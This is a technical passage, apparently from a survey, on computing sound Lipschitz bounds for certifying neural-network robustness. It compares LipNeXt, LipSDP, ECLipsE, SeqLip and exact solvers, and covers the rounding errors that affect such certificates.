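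The check could begin with a single product for each matrix X. For an orthogonal matrix, XᵀX is the identity matrix I, and for any matrix

‖X‖² = ‖XᵀX‖ ≤ 1 + ‖XᵀX − I‖_F.

The rounding error of this product in 64-bit arithmetic is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a matrix 4,096 wide, according to the limit Murray uses. If the deviation from I is large, Gram iteration gives a tighter bound. The billion-parameter model would take about 13 hours at the rate of Murray's program, which is short enough to run once per model.

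The next step is to multiply the bounds. The model has 32 blocks, and each uses three matrices, counting R twice, so small errors compound over 96 factors. If each norm is 0.01% above 1, the product is 1.01 and every certified radius should be 1% smaller. If each is 0.2% above 1, the product is 1.21 and the radii should be 17% smaller. Rounding a large orthogonal matrix to bfloat16 could plausibly raise its norm by about 0.2%, if the rounding errors are independent. The check therefore has to use the weights in the format they will run in. It also has to include the network's first and last layers.

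Even exact norms would not account for rounding errors when the network runs. For bfloat16 and a width of 4,096, n · u is 16, far above the limit of 1 in Murray's program. A user could instead run the finished network in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, where the existing methods come closer to applying.

### Cost and accuracy compared with estimates

LiResNet, which Hu and other colleagues introduced in 2023, is a good comparison because it uses power iteration to estimate the constant of each block during training. BRONet, from 2025, uses an exact orthogonal formula at each frequency. Hu and colleagues give these results for ImageNet, without extra training data. The accuracy column refers to the models trained for a radius of 36/255, and the last column to separate models trained for a radius of 1:

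| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Accuracy | VRA at 36/255 | VRA at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6% | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3% | 37.6% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9% | 40.3% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 22.4% |

The smaller LipNeXt has about 20 times as many parameters as LiResNet but takes only 1.7 times as long per epoch on the same eight graphics cards, partly because it trains in bfloat16. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in that format, so Hu and colleagues trained it in 32-bit arithmetic. BRONet also can't use the fastest hardware routines, because it needs complex numbers.

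LipNeXt's lead in VRA at the smaller radius is narrower than in the table when BRONet trains on additional images from a generative model. BRONet then reaches 40.7%, half a point below the largest LipNeXt. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt leads LiResNet by 8 points.

Size explains much of the lead, so the best test of the training methods is between networks of similar size. Hu and colleagues list several such networks for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, all trained with extra generated images:

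| Method | Parameters | Accuracy | VRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, as in LiResNet | 83 million | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| SLL | 83 million | 85.6% | 76.8% |
| SOC | 83 million | 86.6% | 78.2% |
| Cayley | 68 million | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| BRO | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |

Among the networks with 68 to 83 million parameters, the one trained with power iteration has a VRA within 0.2 points of the best fixed-constant method and higher than two others. Neither an estimate during training nor an exact constraint therefore seems to lower VRA. After training, the power iteration network needs a sound bound for every layer before its 78.1% VRA counts as certified, while Cayley and BRO layers need only a check for rounding.

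A larger network doesn't improve VRA at every radius. Without the generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its VRA on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 73.2% at 36/255 but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting on a small dataset. Among the networks trained without extra data, an AOL network from 2022 still had the highest VRA at 108/255, at 49.0%, although its accuracy was only 71.6%.

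## Semidefinite programs and exact solvers for tighter bounds

The verified programs bound each layer's norm to within about 0.1%, so more Gram iterations would hardly change a certificate. Most of the remaining slack comes from multiplying the norms, which assumes every layer stretches the same difference as far as it can. More offline time can reduce this slack only with a method that considers several layers together.

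### How much a tighter bound could gain

On Tobler and colleagues' MNIST network, the sound certifier passed 95.74% of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. Their attacks failed on 97.46%, so even using the exact Lipschitz constant could certify at most 172 more images.

A tighter bound could help more on the CIFAR-10 network, where 20.5% of test images are neither certified in exact arithmetic nor broken by attacks. Murray takes this as a sign that the global bound is loose. The percentage doesn't directly measure how loose it is, because a better attack might break some of these images, and others may be robust even though the network's true global constant is too large to certify them.

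A tighter bound also helps less if the certificate has to allow for rounding. On this network, the rounding allowance averages 109% of L · ε when the certifier uses no 64-bit measurements. A smaller L doesn't reduce this allowance, which depends on the length of the input and the norms of the separate layers, so halving L would lower the average margin threshold by only about 24%.

### Two layers that stretch different directions

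Adding a ReLU between the layers of the earlier example, which stretch different directions, gives a small network. Hidden neuron 1 receives 2x₁, and the output layer leaves its value unchanged. Hidden neuron 2 receives x₂, and the output layer doubles its value. As before, the product bound is 4 and the true constant is 2.

Rescaling removes this slack. Doubling the weight into neuron 2 and halving the weight out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. The layers then have norms of 2 and 1, and the product bound is 2.

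Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, used an optimizer to find good scaling factors for an ordinary MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. In 31 seconds, the optimizer lowered the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94, which would make every certified radius 22% larger. Any positive factors give a valid bound, so the optimizer can stop early and the bound will still be sound. The program needs upper bounds only for the norms of the final rescaled matrices.

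### LipSDP

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, also uses the fact that an activation's slope has limits. For ReLU and tanh, the slope between any two points is between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by a, its output therefore changes by some b between 0 and a, so

b · (a − b) ≥ 0.

Suppose the input of a network with one hidden layer changes by Δ. The hidden neurons' inputs change by a = W₁Δ, their outputs change by b, and the scores change by W₂b. A number L is a Lipschitz bound if L²‖Δ‖² − ‖W₂b‖² is never negative. LipSDP assigns each neuron i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 and requires

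L²‖Δ‖² − ‖W₂b‖² − 2 · Σ tᵢbᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0

for every Δ and every b, including values of b that the network can't produce. For the values it can produce, the sum is at least zero, so L is a valid bound.

The left-hand side is a quadratic expression in Δ and b. It is never negative exactly when the matrix

[ L²I , −W₁ᵀT ]
[ −TW₁ , 2T − W₂ᵀW₂ ]

has no negative eigenvalue, where T is the diagonal matrix of the weights tᵢ. Finding the smallest L² is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and a condition of this kind on a matrix whose entries are linear in the unknowns. Such problems have no false local minima.

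In the two-layer example, the condition separates into one inequality per neuron:

- Neuron 1 requires L² · (2t₁ − 1) ≥ 4t₁². The smallest L² is 4, at t₁ = 1.
- Neuron 2 requires L² · (2t₂ − 4) ≥ t₂². The smallest L² is 4, at t₂ = 4.

LipSDP therefore returns the true constant, 2. A variant that needs less computation uses the same weight for all neurons in a layer. The best shared weight here is 2.5, which gives a bound of 2.5.

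The slope limits must match the activation. Luo and colleagues point out that the sigmoid function has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, although earlier work reported 1. Using 1 is sound, but it can loosen the product bound by a factor of four for each sigmoid layer.

For deeper networks, the matrix has one row for every input and hidden neuron, which makes 1,808 rows for Tobler and colleagues' MNIST network and 4,608 for their CIFAR-10 network. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) describes the computation needed to solve the program as growing exponentially with depth, while *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) describes it, for a similar program, as cubic in the number of activations. Polynomial growth is more plausible, since standard algorithms solve semidefinite programs to a fixed accuracy in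 polynomial time. If growth is cubic, the MNIST network, with 1,024 hidden neurons, would take about 130 times as much computation as Kuang and colleagues' network, with 200.

### The variant that was wrong

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a more expressive variant that adds weights for pairs of neurons. It assumes that the difference between two neurons' output changes, b₁ − b₂, lies between 0 and the difference between their input changes, a₁ − a₂.

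Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that this is false. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at 0, while another's input rises from 0 to 1, so its output rises by 1. The first input change minus the second is 0.5, but the first output change minus the second is −1. The slope limit holds for each neuron separately, but it can fail for the differences between them because the two neurons can be on different parts of the curve.

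The mistake can produce a bound far below the true constant. Pauli and colleagues' counterexample is a network with one input and two tanh neurons that computes

tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

This is close to a cosine between −π/2 and π/2, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both neurons receive the same input change, so the false assumption implies that their outputs change by equal amounts, which cancel. The faulty variant then accepts any positive L, however small, so a certifier using it could certify almost any radius.

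The correction keeps only the diagonal weights, one per neuron, and ul Abdeen and colleagues adopt it for the same reason. For the tanh network, the corrected program gives a bound of 1, while the product bound is 2. Rescaling can't improve the product bound, so the gain comes entirely from using the fact that the slopes can't be negative.

### Checking the solver's answer

Even with the correct condition, a numerical solver can return an L that is slightly too low, because it works in floating-point arithmetic and stops when it meets the condition to within a tolerance. The smallest valid L² lies at the edge of what the condition allows, so a small violation there gives an L² below that value.

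In the two-layer example, a solver might return L² = 3.99 and t₁ = 1. The matrix for neuron 1 then has an eigenvalue of about −0.002, which counts as zero under a loose tolerance. The reported bound would be 1.9975, which is below the true constant of 2.

A separate check removes the need to trust the solver. The program fixes L and the weights, builds the matrix, and tests whether it has a negative eigenvalue. Any weights that pass prove the bound, even if they aren't optimal. The Cholesky test that Rump uses for spectral norms would work here, with the same kind of allowance for rounding. If the test fails, the program can raise L, adjust the weights and try again. One test takes much less computation than the search, which has to solve systems with similar matrices many times.

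### ECLipsE

ECLipsE, from 2024, replaces LipSDP's large matrix with a sequence of smaller ones. For a ReLU network with N linear layers it works as follows:

1. Start with M₀ = I.
2. For each hidden layer ℓ, choose a diagonal matrix Λ of weights and compute M_ℓ = Λ − ¼ΛW_ℓM_{ℓ−1}⁻¹W_ℓᵀΛ. All the eigenvalues of M_ℓ must be positive.
3. Return the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_N M_{N−1}⁻¹W_Nᵀ.

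Each M_ℓ defines a measure √(dᵀM_ℓd) of the difference d between two inputs' values after layer ℓ. Kuang and colleagues show that the difference measured this way never grows from one layer to the next. The hidden layers therefore add no factors to the bound, and only the last layer converts the result back to Euclidean distance.

The small conditions together are equivalent to the large one. However, ECLipsE sets each layer's weights without accounting for layers beyond the next one, so its bound can be higher than LipSDP's. The number of steps grows linearly with depth. A faster version computes one shared weight per layer with a formula, so it needs no solver. Its bound can be looser, but in exact arithmetic it never exceeds the product bound.

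The following values for the two small examples follow from these formulas:

| Method | Two-layer ReLU example | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 4 | 2 |
| Product bound after the best rescaling | 2 | 2 |
| ECLipsE with the formula | 3.02 | 1.41 |
| LipSDP, one weight per layer | 2.5 | 1 |
| LipSDP, one weight per neuron | 2 | 1 |
| True constant | 2 | 0.93 |

On the MNIST network whose product bound was 26.78, ECLipsE gave a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Kuang and colleagues expected LipSDP to take several times longer. Certified radii would be 50% larger with the ECLipsE bound than with the product bound. Rescaling achieved slightly more than half of the reduction in about a tenth of the time. Kuang and colleagues add that the difference almost disappears in some other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimizer.

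These figures bound the whole score vector, but a certifier needs a bound for each margin. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the final matrix M also provides those:

L_ij = √((w_i − w_j)ᵀ M⁻¹ (w_i − w_j)),

where w_i and w_j are the rows of the last layer for the two classes. The expensive part therefore still runs once per model, and the fast margin check stays the same.

The connection between layers is essential for a tighter bound. To speed up training, ul Abdeen and colleagues split LipSDP into a separate program for each layer. The best value for each layer is the square of its spectral norm, so multiplying these values seems to recover the product bound.

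### Bounds for one input at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE-Gen-Local narrows the slope limits for a ball around one input. It first runs the network at the centre of the ball. At each layer, it then computes a Lipschitz bound for every neuron's input. The input's value at the centre, plus or minus this bound times the ball's radius, gives the range of values the neuron can receive. A ReLU has a slope of 1 if its range is entirely positive and 0 if its range is entirely negative. If every ReLU in a layer has a fixed slope, the algorithm merges that layer with the next into a single matrix.

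For the tanh network around x = 0 with a radius of 0.1, one neuron's input stays between 0.9 and 1.1, and the other's between −1.1 and −0.9. Both slopes then lie between 0.359 and 0.487. The output is the difference between the two neurons, so it changes at a rate of at most 0.128. This is also the true local constant and is about an eighth of the global bound.

The slope limits must cover the whole range, as they do in Xu and Sivaranjani's general definition. But their printed formula for tanh takes the maximum slope from whichever end of the range is closer to zero. For a range from −1 to 1, this gives 0.42, although tanh has a slope of 1 at zero, so an implementation of the formula could return a bound that is too low. The released code may handle this case correctly, but that is worth checking before relying on it.

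Xu and Sivaranjani also check the solver's answer for each layer against that layer's condition, and use the closed formula if the check fails. They describe the formula as free of numerical problems. It does avoid the solver's errors, but a sound certifier must still allow for rounding errors in the matrix inverses and the largest eigenvalue computed at the end.

They report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite methods. When the region is small enough, their bounds approach the norm of the network's Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) at the region's centre. One set of tests used random networks with 5 inputs, 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 neurons per layer, which are much narrower than Tobler and colleagues' networks.

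If a local method took 4 minutes and 46 seconds per image, as the global ECLipsE run did, repeating this computation for a test set of 10,000 images would take 33 days. A user could apply it only to images that fail the global check but withstand attacks. On the CIFAR-10 network, that would leave about 2,050 images, which would take just under a week at the same rate. That network is much larger than the one ECLipsE was timed on, so only the closed formula is likely to be practical there.

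The certifier also needs the input and the weights at certification time. Fewer neurons have a fixed slope in larger regions, and Kuang and colleagues note that methods based on neurons' ranges stop being informative there.

### SeqLip and exact solvers

LipSDP and ECLipsE without local ranges ignore biases, so their bounds must hold for the worst possible biases. If both neurons in the tanh network had the same bias, the neurons would cancel and the true constant would be 0, but the bound would still be 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that this looseness can grow in proportion to a layer's width, and expect it to compound with depth.

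SeqLip, by Scaman and Virmaux, searches over patterns of which neurons pass their input on and which block it. It splits the network into pairs of adjacent layers, finds the pattern that gives the largest norm for each pair, and multiplies these norms. Searching every pattern gives an upper bound, but a layer of 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ patterns, too many to check one by one.

A greedy search changes one neuron at a time and stops when no change increases the norm, so it can miss the maximum. Suppose a network has one input, one output and six hidden neurons, one of which contributes 3 to the slope while the other five contribute −1 each. Starting with every neuron off, the search turns on the neuron that contributes 3 and then stops, because turning on any other would reduce the total. The largest possible slope has size 5, reached when only the five negative neurons are on. The greedy result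 can therefore be smaller than SeqLip's bound, and is never larger. It may still exceed the true Lipschitz constant, because other steps in SeqLip's bound add slack, but there is no proof that it does.

Exact solvers also account for which patterns an input can trigger. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) computed local constants by mixed-integer programming, which optimizes over a mixture of whole and real numbers. In an encoding of this kind, each ReLU has a variable s that is 1 if the neuron passes its input v on and 0 if it blocks it. If v lies between −V and V, the constraints

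−V · (1 − s) ≤ v ≤ V · s

make s agree with the sign of v. Similar constraints describe how each s passes on or blocks the gradient, and the solver looks for the largest gradient in the region.

An integer program's bound can be much lower than one based on slopes alone. In an example from Kuang and colleagues, one neuron computes y = ReLU(1000x) and the next computes ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is a million, and slope limits alone can't improve it. But y is never negative, so the second neuron always outputs 0 and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. An integer program would find this constant because it tracks the neurons' values as well as their slopes.

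Exact solvers take exponential time in the worst case. In one setting, Jordan and Dimakis needed about 69 seconds to compute each exact value for networks with only 60 hidden neurons, while Tobler and colleagues' MNIST network has 1,024 hidden neurons. Jordan and Dimakis's solver also handles distances other than the Euclidean distance, under which finding the largest gradient length is a quadratic problem.

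Solvers of this type usually keep an upper bound on the maximum as they run. If they stop early, that bound is still valid apart from numerical error, whereas the largest gradient norm found so far is only a lower estimate. Even a finished run works to floating-point tolerances, so its result also needs a separate check.

### Networks trained against the product bound

These methods may tighten the bound less for a network trained to have a small product bound. Many different weights compute the same function but have different product bounds. If the loss penalizes the product, the optimizer can reduce the product by moving towards better-balanced weights without changing the predictions. Ordinary training lacks this penalty, and Kuang and colleagues cite published cases in which the product bound was between 100 and more than 10²⁰ times too high.

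On the MNIST network that Leino and colleagues trained with GloRo, the true global Lipschitz constant was at least 83% of the product bound, so even computing it exactly would enlarge the certified radii by at most 20%. On Kuang and colleagues' ordinary network, ECLipsE alone gave a bound that was 50% of the product bound, although the two networks differ in more than their training.

Kuang and colleagues argue more generally that the product bound "becomes tight when penalized" in networks with many spare parameters. They prove this only for networks that have no activations and whose layers multiply to the identity matrix. The smallest possible product of the layers' norms is then 1, which is also the network's true Lipschitz constant.

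Their MNIST experiment tests whether it also holds with activations. It compares the training loss of several kinds of network under a fixed limit on the Lipschitz bound. Sandwich networks use ReLU and satisfy LipSDP's condition by construction. Two other kinds had a penalty on the product bound, one with ReLU and one with a new activation that replaces each value by its cosine and sine:

| Limit on the Lipschitz bound | Sandwich | Product bound, ReLU | Product bound, cosine and sine |
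|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 21.5 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

For ReLU, the results support the claim only under loose limits. At the seven tightest of the ten limits, the ReLU networks trained on the product had a higher loss than Sandwich, about eight times as high at the four tightest. At the three loosest limits, their loss was slightly lower. If the penalty removed all the slack, the ReLU networks should have matched Sandwich at every limit. Tight limits matter most for robustness, so a better bound could still help there.

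The cosine and sine activation did much better and had the lowest loss of the six methods at seven limits. It preserves the length of every small change because the squares of a sine and a cosine sum to 1, so it avoids the slack caused by neurons that block their input. But Tobler and colleagues' certifier doesn't accept it, and Murray's rounding analysis assumes activations that a computer can evaluate exactly.

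The practical effect of the differences in loss is unclear. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit, and Kuang and colleagues didn't measure VRA. The networks differed in their layers and training procedures as well as their bounds. A more direct test would train one ReLU network against its product bound, then run ECLipsE on the trained weights to measure how much slack remained.
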